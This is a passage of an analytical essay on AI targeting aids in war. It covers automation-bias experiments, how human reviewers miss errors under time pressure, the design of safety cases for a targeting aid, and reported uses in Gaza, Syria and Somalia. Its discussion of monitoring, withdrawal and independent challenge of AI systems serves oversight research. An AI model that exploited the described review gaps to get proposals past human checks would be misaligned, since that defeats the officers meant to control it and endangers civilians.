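Reviewers have to rush when they have too little time for the number of proposals. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, 1,000 proposals need 200 hours, and a team with 50 hours can spend only three minutes on each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites evidence that when promotions left patent examiners less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

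Hurried approval also distorts the force's records. A force learns of most errors only when a reviewer catches them. The unhurried team records 70 errors and the hurried team 30, so the hurried team's aid appears to make less than half as many errors. If the force then counts every approved proposal as correct, the aid's accuracy in the hurried team's log will be 97 per cent, when it is really 90. Approval logs are therefore poor evidence of accuracy unless someone has separately measured how many errors the reviewers miss.

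### Checking with the aid's own data

More time does not help a reviewer find errors in the aid's data if the screen shows only that data. Of the 100 wrong proposals, suppose the aid misread clear video in 60 and relied on an old map that lists a school as a barracks in the other 40. A reviewer who sees the same video and map can catch some of the video errors but none of the map errors. If the reviewer catches 70 per cent of the video errors, that is 42, and the other 58 wrong proposals get through. A recent report from someone in the town might expose 28 of the map errors, which would reduce the 58 to 30.

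A second reviewer at the same screen has the same problem. If two reviewers each independently miss 30 of 100 errors, about nine get past both, but if they miss the same 30, the second reviewer catches no additional errors.

Experiments with AI reviewers illustrate both effects, though they are not evidence about people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, so extra reviewers helped. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts containing figures from company accounts. It caught about a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line of the original accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine lines.

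Human Rights Watch makes the legal version of this argument. It says that if the aid's inferences are unreliable and the screen does not show this, the officer applies the law to information he or she cannot check. The officer might then reason correctly about distinction and still approve an attack on the school.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice despite good grounds to accept it. Both have contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, errors in the Patriot system's automated identification and crews' habit of relying on its automated settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and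 Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers about 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people defer to it more than none does. However, these figures include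 people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not rates of automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (plausible range 4.4 to 12.1 per cent), and the public an estimated 18.2 per cent.

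That does not mean cadets would catch 92 of every 100 wrong proposals, because they gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer in a targeting cell usually sees the aid's proposal first. Participants whose first answer already matched the wrong advice also seem to be counted as resisting it, although they had nothing to switch. The study's finding on algorithm aversion has a similar weakness. It reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but the number of trials behind that figure roughly equals all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

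*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. The 135 laboratory and 423 online participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online.

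The two experiments differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably arose because only the cadets could check the advice against features in the picture. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory, since the mark had disappeared, and they were not very confident in their first answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check. By that reasoning, an officer who sees only a name and a score is more likely to defer than one who can send a drone to look at the warehouse.

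The best evidence on how experts use language models comes from doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

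Long experience does not remove the effect either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

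Human review can still work well. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists judged that 6.5 per cent of a model's answers contained clinically significant fabrications. Cardiologists working with the model usually spotted these, and together they made fewer errors overall. But they were checking answers in their own field, where review is most likely to work.

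### From volunteers to targeting staff

Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by arguing that soldiers had no reason to perform differently at identifying aircraft. The later result for cadets weakens that defence, because cadets followed wrong advice at an estimated rate less than half the public's. Figures from online volunteers may therefore overstate how often trained staff defer.

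The cadets were students, though, not targeting staff, and only 45 per cent of those invited took part. The exercise took about 12 minutes, and nobody was waiting for their list of targets. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. They suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better performance, but the study cannot show this, because the academy also selects its students.

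There is also reason to expect targeting staff to do worse than the volunteers. Half of the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, and a force is unlikely to field such an inaccurate aid. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that controlled research on human oversight mostly uses artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. The safest conclusion from these experiments is that people often defer to wrong advice, and that they do so less when they have training and a realistic chance to check. None of the percentages can be used in the calculation for 1,000 proposals as the rate at which a particular headquarters catches errors.

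### Explanations and confidence scores

An aid's explanations of its proposals may not help a reviewer catch more errors, though designers often hope they will. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is unsurprising when the explanation comes from the same data as the proposal. "Trucks arrive nightly, consistent with ammunition storage" sounds convincing whether the warehouse holds ammunition or food. An explanation is more useful if it shows the reviewer where to check, for example by linking to the original video and giving the date of the map.

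People can also defer more to an aid when they are told it has passed its tests. Cadets switched their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. It is sensible to trust a tested system more, and Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the label had no connection to whether the advice was right. If a force announces that its aid has passed legal review, its officers may similarly check the aid's advice less, even if the review approved it for a different kind of target.

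Confidence scores can help reviewers decide where to spend their time, provided the scores are accurate. The team with 50 hours for 1,000 proposals catches 30 of the 100 errors when it spends three minutes on each proposal. Suppose the aid gives 200 proposals low scores, and the team spends 11 minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the other 800. Assume that an 11-minute review catches 80 per cent of errors and a one-minute review catches 10 per cent. If 70 of the errors are in the low-scoring proposals, the team catches 59, almost twice as many as before. If the aid is overconfident and only 10 of the errors are there, the team catches 17, fewer than if it had ignored the scores.

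A force could also make officers commit to their own judgement before they see the aid's. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust. In targeting, the officer would classify the warehouse from the raw video and then see the aid's answer. This takes longer, but a force could do it for a random sample of proposals. It is impossible when the aid has found the target by searching more data than any officer could read.

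### A trial that would count as evidence

A convincing trial would take place in an exercise, with the staff who will use the aid, their normal sources and their expected workload. Testers would mix wrong proposals with right ones without telling the reviewers which were wrong. Some of the wrong proposals should be based on misread images and others on old addresses. A few should identify the target correctly but omit a later report that displaced families had moved in, because reviewers are supposed to notice changed circumstances as well as software errors.

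The catch rate alone is not enough, since a reviewer can catch errors by rejecting almost everything.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals rejected, of 100 | Right proposals rejected, of 900 | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 70 | 45 | 3.4% |
| Rejects seven in ten at random | 70 | 630 | 10% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Testers should also ask officers for a short reason for each decision. Lawyers who do not know which proposals were planted should then judge whether each reason refers to evidence about the target. An officer who rejects a planted error because "the score was low" would probably have approved it with a higher score.

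A comparison group should do the same work without the aid, in the time it would normally have. The 2025 trial with doctors compared sound advice with flawed advice, so it shows that errors in the advice do harm, but not whether doctors would have done better without the model. A trial of a targeting aid needs to test both whether flawed advice does harm and whether people do better without the aid.

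Testing reviewers with planted errors takes many hours if the errors are as rare as they would be in real use. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 60 and 78 per cent, and the range is wider if only a few officers took part. If the aid is wrong once in a hundred proposals, reviewers would have to check 10,000 proposals to meet 100 errors at that rate, which would take 2,000 hours at 12 minutes each. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but it may make reviewers unusually suspicious. Testers could plant errors at two or three rates and see whether the catch rate falls as errors become rarer.

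The US Air Force's DASH experiments are the closest public example of this design. In DASH 2, held in 2025, crews matched weapons to targets with and without AI tools. The tools' accuracy was on par with human performance, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), although a general told Breaking Defense (2025) that not all of the AI's plans would work. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the plans that people made unaided. These results measure whether a plan would work tactically, not whether its target was lawful. Henley also describes operators' growing trust in the tools as a success. The published accounts do not mention planted errors, so they do not show whether that trust would have kept operators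 from noticing a bad plan.

### Does approval preserve legal judgement?

Supporters of human approval argue it keeps the legal decision with a person who can consider things the aid does not measure. An officer may know that the offensive has been postponed, so destroying the warehouse now offers little advantage, or may decide to wait until the market next door closes. An air force captain who took part in DASH 2 said the experiment showed how human-machine teaming can improve performance "without losing operator judgment". Kahn and colleagues add that automation bias is a human failing that training can reduce. If a force's procedures tell staff to trust an aid more than its accuracy warrants, they attribute the problem to the commanders who wrote those procedures.

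Critics reply that speed leaves the officer with no real decision. Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that soldiers under time pressure tend to act on an output without verifying it thoroughly, and that mass-producing targets can reduce human control to pressing a button. The reported 20-second checks in Gaza are the best-known example. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

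The critics are right that a signature proves nothing about judgement. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. Commanders don't need to read every option, but nobody can seriously review proposals that arrive at close to that rate. A force can avoid this problem, as supporters say, because it chooses how many proposals to act on and how many people check them. It can measure how long its officers need to reach an acceptable catch rate, then limit approvals to what they have time to review. If each review takes 12 minutes and the team has 50 hours of reviewing time, the limit is 250 proposals, even if the aid produces 1,000.

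## What would a safety case for a targeting aid have to argue?

After measuring a targeting aid's errors, scoring its casualty forecasts and watching officers use it, a force still has to decide whether the results together justify fielding it. Engineers in other dangerous industries explain that decision in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It sets out how the existing test results are supposed to support that conclusion, so that someone else can look for weak steps in the argument.

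### Origins and parts

Companies in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries once showed that their designs were safe by following detailed rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because it did not encourage companies to assess all the dangers of their own systems. In 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led Britain to adopt safety cases for its offshore industry, according to *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022).

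Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective (the top claim), arguments, evidence and a scope (the conditions in which the argument holds). The top claim has to be about an outcome, because a claim about process, such as "We tested the aid with the best available methods", would be true even if the aid had failed every test. Readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the system is safe, as Shoker and Dorsey want. Usually the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a regulator or senior manager decides.

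Practitioners mostly think that safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do. AI companies have started to use them anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star", and the company had introduced them by November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's cases concern the risk that a model misbehaves during training, so an army could use the method, but the cases provide no evidence about its target lists.

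### Drawing the argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects them. Suppose testers check 1,000 buildings that an aid proposed and find that 12 were civilian. That result is evidence for the claim that at most 2 in 100 of the aid's proposals will be wrong in the coming campaign. The arithmetic supports that figure with 95 per cent confidence, but the argument also has to explain why the campaign will resemble the test.

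Engineers often draw a safety case's argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. The main claim is at the top of the page, and lines lead down through smaller claims to the evidence.

| Symbol | What it contains | Example for a targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle (goal) | A claim | At most 2 in 100 proposed buildings are civilian. |
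| Parallelogram (strategy) | The way smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately for each type of building. |
| Circle (solution) | A reference to evidence | The report on 1,000 checked proposals |
| Box with rounded ends (context) | The conditions in which a claim applies | Rural districts of one region, in summer |
| Oval marked A (assumption) | Something the authors take to be true | The enemy does not know which reports the aid reads. |
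| Oval marked J (justification) | The reason for a choice | Why an error rate of 2 in 100 is acceptable |
| Diamond | A claim that still lacks support | The aid works as well in winter. |

Porter and colleagues quote a description of such cases as giving "defeasible reasons" for a belief, meaning reasons that can be defeated by new information, which engineers call a defeater. A defeater may contradict the claim itself, for instance if a later check of 200 proposals finds 10 civilian buildings. It may discredit the evidence, for instance if the people who labelled the buildings relied on the same faulty report as the aid. Or it may break the link between the evidence and the claim. A sound test in summer can still be weak evidence of how the aid will perform in winter, when trucks deliver fuel to ordinary houses.

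A safety case should state each doubt beside the step it threatens. It can then answer the doubt with new evidence or narrow the claim, for example by limiting the aid to summer use. If neither is possible and the force wants to proceed anyway, the case should name the person who accepted the remaining doubt and give the reason.

### Legal and moral claims

Safety cases already cover some legal claims, though compliance with the law of war is a different kind of claim from "the brakes will hold". The British Ministry of Defence uses them to demonstrate both tolerable safety and compliance with legislation. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) proposes the same form of argument for human rights, in which the writers of a safety case must use evidence to justify their claims to another party.

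Porter and colleagues make ethical acceptability the top claim of their argument, which they illustrate with an imaginary robot taxi service. They define a use as acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to it. They support the top claim with claims about benefit, unjustified harm, human autonomy and the fair distribution of all three, and use transparency to support these.

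A targeting aid would have great difficulty meeting that standard. The law of war permits some attacks that planners expect to kill civilians, and a family living beside the warehouse could reasonably object to being among them. A defender might reply that people can accept the laws of war as fair without consenting to any particular strike, but that changes the question from whether the use is acceptable to whether the rules are. Porter and colleagues also want affected people to help write the case. A force cannot consult the residents of an enemy-held town, but it could ask people displaced from the town or aid agencies working there.

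A claim about IHL is therefore easier to argue than one about ethics, but a force that proves its targeting aid complies with IHL has not proved that using it is ethical. The ethical version of the safety case is still a useful model because it separates moral premises from facts. In a case about IHL, the acceptable error rate is a moral premise, and the notation lists it separately so that critics can find it.

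No published safety case seems to have compliance with IHL as its top claim, though armed forces may hold classified ones. The closest public example is probably Athena AI, an Australian targeting tool that identifies people and objects that soldiers may not attack. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), a case study of its design, describes how the developers worked with ethicists and legal researchers. A safety case for such a tool would have to focus on the protected buildings it misses, because an officer may assume that an unmarked building is safe to attack.

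### The top claim for one aid

Suppose a force wants to use a language model, in a fixed configuration, to propose buildings as military objectives. The model reads combined reports from drones, intercepts and informants, and looks only for ammunition stores. A linked tool estimates how many people are inside and nearby. An officer reviews every proposal.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a set of definitions for American defence, offers a general top claim that, within its scope and throughout its life, the system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". A real case has to define "unacceptable". The sample case by Buhl and colleagues sets the threshold at a yearly chance of one in ten million that the AI system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. That threshold suits rare catastrophes, but a targeting aid is more likely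 to kill five or ten civilians at a time, repeatedly, so its case needs an error rate.

The top claim could be that at most 1 in 100 of the buildings that staff at a named headquarters approve is civilian, and that the staff have the information they need to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive. The claim would apply only when they use this version of the aid to propose ammunition stores as targets in the rural districts of one region, and spend 12 minutes reviewing each proposal. It would not cover people, towns or any other kind of target, and it would expire with the next update to the model.

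The sample case mainly argues that the AI is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A safety case for a targeting aid cannot rely mainly on inability, because the force wants the aid for its ability to find things to attack. Inability can still support one part of the case. If separate software rejects every proposal except ammunition stores in approved districts, the force can argue that the aid is unable to nominate a person.

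### Seven sub-claims

Everything below has to hold for the top claim to hold. The figures are illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | A finding that would defeat it | Can present methods support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the test reports resemble those the aid will read, and the labels follow a stated legal definition. | A random sample of recent reports from the region, labels from two separate teams, and inspections of some buildings | Both teams relied on the same mistaken informant. | Partly. They can for a region the force already watches, but not for an unknown future war. |
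| **Classification:** at most 2 in 100 proposed buildings are civilian. | 1,000 checked proposals, at most 12 of them wrong | A fresh check of 200 proposals finds 10 wrong. | Yes, if someone can find out what the buildings contained |
| **Harm forecasts:** the true number of people falls within the tool's 90 per cent range about nine times in ten. | Scored forecasts, with approved strikes reported separately | The tool misses displaced families who shelter with residents. | Yes for people present, but not for whether the harm is excessive |
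| **Users:** officers reject at least 60 in 100 wrong proposals and at most 5 in 100 right ones. | An exercise with planted errors and the planned workload | The planted errors were easier to spot than the aid's own. | Yes, though no force seems to have published such a trial |
| **Limits on use:** staff use the aid only for ammunition stores in the approved districts. | Attempts to get other proposals past the blocking software, and logs of use | A tester gets the aid to propose a person. | Partly. Software can block proposals, but staff may ask a different chatbot. |
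| **Monitoring:** the force notices within four weeks if the aid's error rate triples. | A weekly recheck of proposals chosen at random | Nobody can establish what most of the buildings contained. | Partly. It depends on access to the buildings or to good intelligence. |
| **Withdrawal:** the force stops using the aid within a day of a stated warning sign, and can plan without it. | Unannounced drills, and a named officer with the power to stop it | In a drill, staff without the aid cannot complete their checks. | Partly. A drill shows that the force can stop, not that it would stop during an offensive. |

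The figure in the top claim follows from the sub-claims on classification and users. Out of 10,000 proposals, at most 200 are wrong, and the officers reject 120 of those. They also reject 490 of the 9,800 right ones. They therefore approve 9,390 buildings, of which 80 (0.85 per cent) are civilian, just inside the limit of 1 in 100.

The same calculation shows how two sound trials can support a false conclusion. Suppose half of the aid's errors come from an out-of-date map that the officers also use, so the officers catch none of these. If the testers planted only errors caused by misread reports, they would measure a catch rate of 60 in 100. In the field the officers would catch 60 of the 200 errors and approve 140, and about 1.5 per cent of approved buildings would be civilian. Both trial reports would be accurate, and only someone who read them together would notice the fault in the argument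 that combines them.

Using the aid outside its approved conditions can do more damage than a slightly inaccurate classifier. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) proposes a way to support a numerical safety target with evidence from both testing and operation. Suppose 3 per cent of proposals, or 300, concern buildings outside the approved districts, where nobody has measured the error rate. A cautious reviewer has to allow for all 300 being wrong. In that case, even if the aid made no errors inside the approved districts, 120 of the 9,335 buildings the officers approved would be civilian, or about 1.3 per cent. More tests inside the districts could not lower that figure, so the force would have to block the other proposals or test the aid on them.

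The same paper distinguishes a numerical target from the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". This rule, which British engineers call ALARP, resembles the duty in Article 57 to take every feasible precaution. A safety case for a targeting aid therefore needs to argue that the aid meets both the target and the rule. A low error rate does not excuse neglecting an easy precaution, such as keeping a current list of clinics.

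Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems have no stable ground truth, so developers argue instead that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Nobody formally certified most of those people or programs, so if a force compares its targeting aid with its own analysts, the strength of its argument depends on how good those analysts were.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

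A safety case that relies on monitoring would have to show how quickly the monitoring would detect a rise in the aid's error rate, and how many wrong proposals would be approved in the meantime. Suppose the headquarters reviews 250 proposals a week, rechecks 50 of them thoroughly, and raises the alarm if at least three of the 50 are wrong. If the aid's error rate stays at 2 per cent, there will be a false alarm about one week in 13. If the rate triples to 6 per cent, the alarm has a 58 per cent chance of sounding in any given week and a 97 per cent chance of sounding within four weeks. Over those four weeks the aid would make about 60 wrong proposals, and officers who catch 60 per cent of wrong proposals would approve 24 of them.

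In enemy-held territory, staff may have to base the recheck on the same reports the aid used, and will then miss the errors those reports caused. The force could check more proposals or set a lower threshold, accepting more false alarms, but neither would solve this problem.

A rule for withdrawing the aid could borrow from OpenAI's training guidelines. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a news report in Chinese by Bu, reports that a training run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. A force could likewise have the software stop issuing proposals whenever staff miss the weekly recheck. However, pausing a training run mainly wastes money and time, while losing the aid during an offensive could get soldiers killed, so a commander would be strongly tempted to override the rule. The safety case should state who may do so, and the staff need regular practice at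 working without the aid.

The table gives no number for whether the expected harm would be excessive. The safety case should mark that judgement as unsupported and assign it to the officer for each strike. Using a casualty cut-off instead would make the diagram look complete without showing whether the harm would be excessive.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot duct, a danger designers had introduced in stages from about 1969.

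The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The government commissioned the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and *The Nimrod Review* appeared in 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

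BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, but gave the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". He added in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had taken no part in the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

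A widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years, lay behind all this. People could easily come to believe the same of a targeting aid that had proposed 5,000 buildings without a complaint, especially if nobody had checked what the buildings were. The worked case would also fail as the Nimrod's did if a supplier wrote it and left "winter performance" open, and a busy ministry approved it for the whole year. To prevent that, the scope must exclude every use that depends on a sub-claim that is still open.

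Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230, and he told the engineers in 2017 that safety cases remain "invaluable". But the problem went beyond one careless team. He listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, from excessive length to audits that examined only the process. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one witness described auditors who chased paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground.

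### The charge that safety cases seek confirmation

Of the dozen faults, the most important for a targeting aid is that safety cases tended to be what Haddon-Cave called "self-fulfilling prophesies", written to show that a platform was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe. He warned that Goal Structuring Notation could encourage this, because people using it start with the conclusion they want to reach. The basic diagram requires support for every box but doesn't require reasons for doubt, and a supplier who will be paid only if the force approves the aid has little incentive to add them.

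Haddon-Cave also recommended an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York, who warned against the "apologetic" safety case, in which something does not quite work but the writers explain why that is acceptable. In a targeting case, the excuses could depend on each other. The writers might admit in the section on classification that the aid flags bakeries but say that officers will catch them, then admit in the section on officers that officers miss errors but say that the aid rarely makes any.

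As part of his remedy, Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid similarly wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled". This is sensible, but authors who want approval can still write an optimistic risk case.

A stronger reply is to have someone independent challenge the case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as Bu describes them, someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in it, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissent report. The team has to respond, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a further step, in which four outside organisations assess the company's models and safeguards from a secure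 site inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and disputes. A defence ministry could adopt the same arrangement with security-cleared assessors.

QinetiQ's conduct shows that appointing an independent adviser does not guarantee a proper review. A ministry could test its reviewers by planting flaws in a draft safety case, much as testers plant wrong proposals in an exercise. It might swap the summer and winter test reports, or remove the page about displaced families. Reviewers who approve the flawed draft have not read it properly, and the ministry would learn this before anyone relied on their approval.

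Critics also want authors to state how confident they are in each step, because small doubts about each one can add up to serious doubt about the whole case. Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each of the seven sub-claims. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. However the doubts are related, the chance is at least 65 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent for the whole case, reviewers would need to be about 99.3 per cent sure of each sub-claim.

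These percentages are partly personal judgements, and a team that wants approval can inflate them, but they are still useful for finding the weakest step. If reviewers are 99 per cent sure of each of six sub-claims but only 60 per cent sure that a commander would withdraw the aid when the rules require it, they cannot be more than 60 per cent sure of the whole case, and another 10,000 classifier trials would not raise that limit.

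The Nimrod case also wasn't revised in response to events such as the ruptured duct. Defenders of the method answer that a safety case should change along with the system. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates a case automatically as test and monitoring results arrive, and a registry in which oversight bodies can compare successive versions. The software can record a new error rate, but a person still has to decide whether the argument holds at that rate. OpenAI's guidelines require a plan to pause the affected training runs immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. For a targeting aid, the defeaters in the table could be the list of such problems.

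Updating a safety case also tends to make it longer. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* reports that British offshore safety cases now run to 400 to 800 pages, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. A review of British nuclear regulation, quoted by NEI Magazine, says safety cases should again be documents that operators use, not "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". Haddon-Cave advised keeping them short and having the armed force write them, with a major role for the people who operate the equipment. Under this approach, the supplier of a language model would provide test results and technical details, and the headquarters that uses the model would help write the argument. The officers on duty need about one page of the safety case, listing the approved conditions of use, the buildings the aid most often gets wrong,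 and the findings that should make them switch it off.

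## Does the record of past wars count as evidence?

Armed forces have already used AI targeting aids in Gaza, Somalia, Syria and Iran, so they should hold some of the evidence needed for a safety case. Almost none of it is public, so outsiders depend on anonymous officers, journalists and groups that count the dead. These sources can show that civilians died in a war where a force used an aid, but they rarely show whether the aid made those deaths more or less likely.

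### Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters. They said reviewers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

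The error rate of about 10 per cent comes from the same article. Staff had reportedly checked several hundred randomly chosen names from the list by hand and found that about 90 per cent of the people were affiliated with Hamas, after which the army authorised much wider use. The error rate is therefore a share of the people on the list, not of Gaza's civilians. If the staff checked 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7 and 14 per cent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000.

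Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence that the system respects distinction, because affiliation with Hamas does not make someone a lawful target. The officers said the system sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a name with a fighter. It is also unclear what evidence the staff used to mark a name as correct. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have missed some of its mistakes.

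Israel's army disputes this account. It said it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that analysts must examine each target independently. The army's logs could probably settle much of the dispute, since they should show whether the software gave people scores and how long an officer spent on each person.

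The army has been more open about the Gospel, the system that proposes buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said that the system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. These figures don't show how many of the targets were right.

The officers who spoke to +972 also said that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior fighter, whereas it had previously accepted none for such targets. If that is true, many more civilians would have died even if every name on Lavender's list had been correct.

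### Somalia and Syria

American forces began using Project Maven's image recognition in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, looks for a change in civilian harm from that date.

Shabibi begins with a strike during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in the strike. The vehicle was carrying three men who, according to the survivor, were on their way home from work at an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile. A test that scored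 only vehicle detection would have counted the detection as a success.

For Somalia, Shabibi compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
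| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

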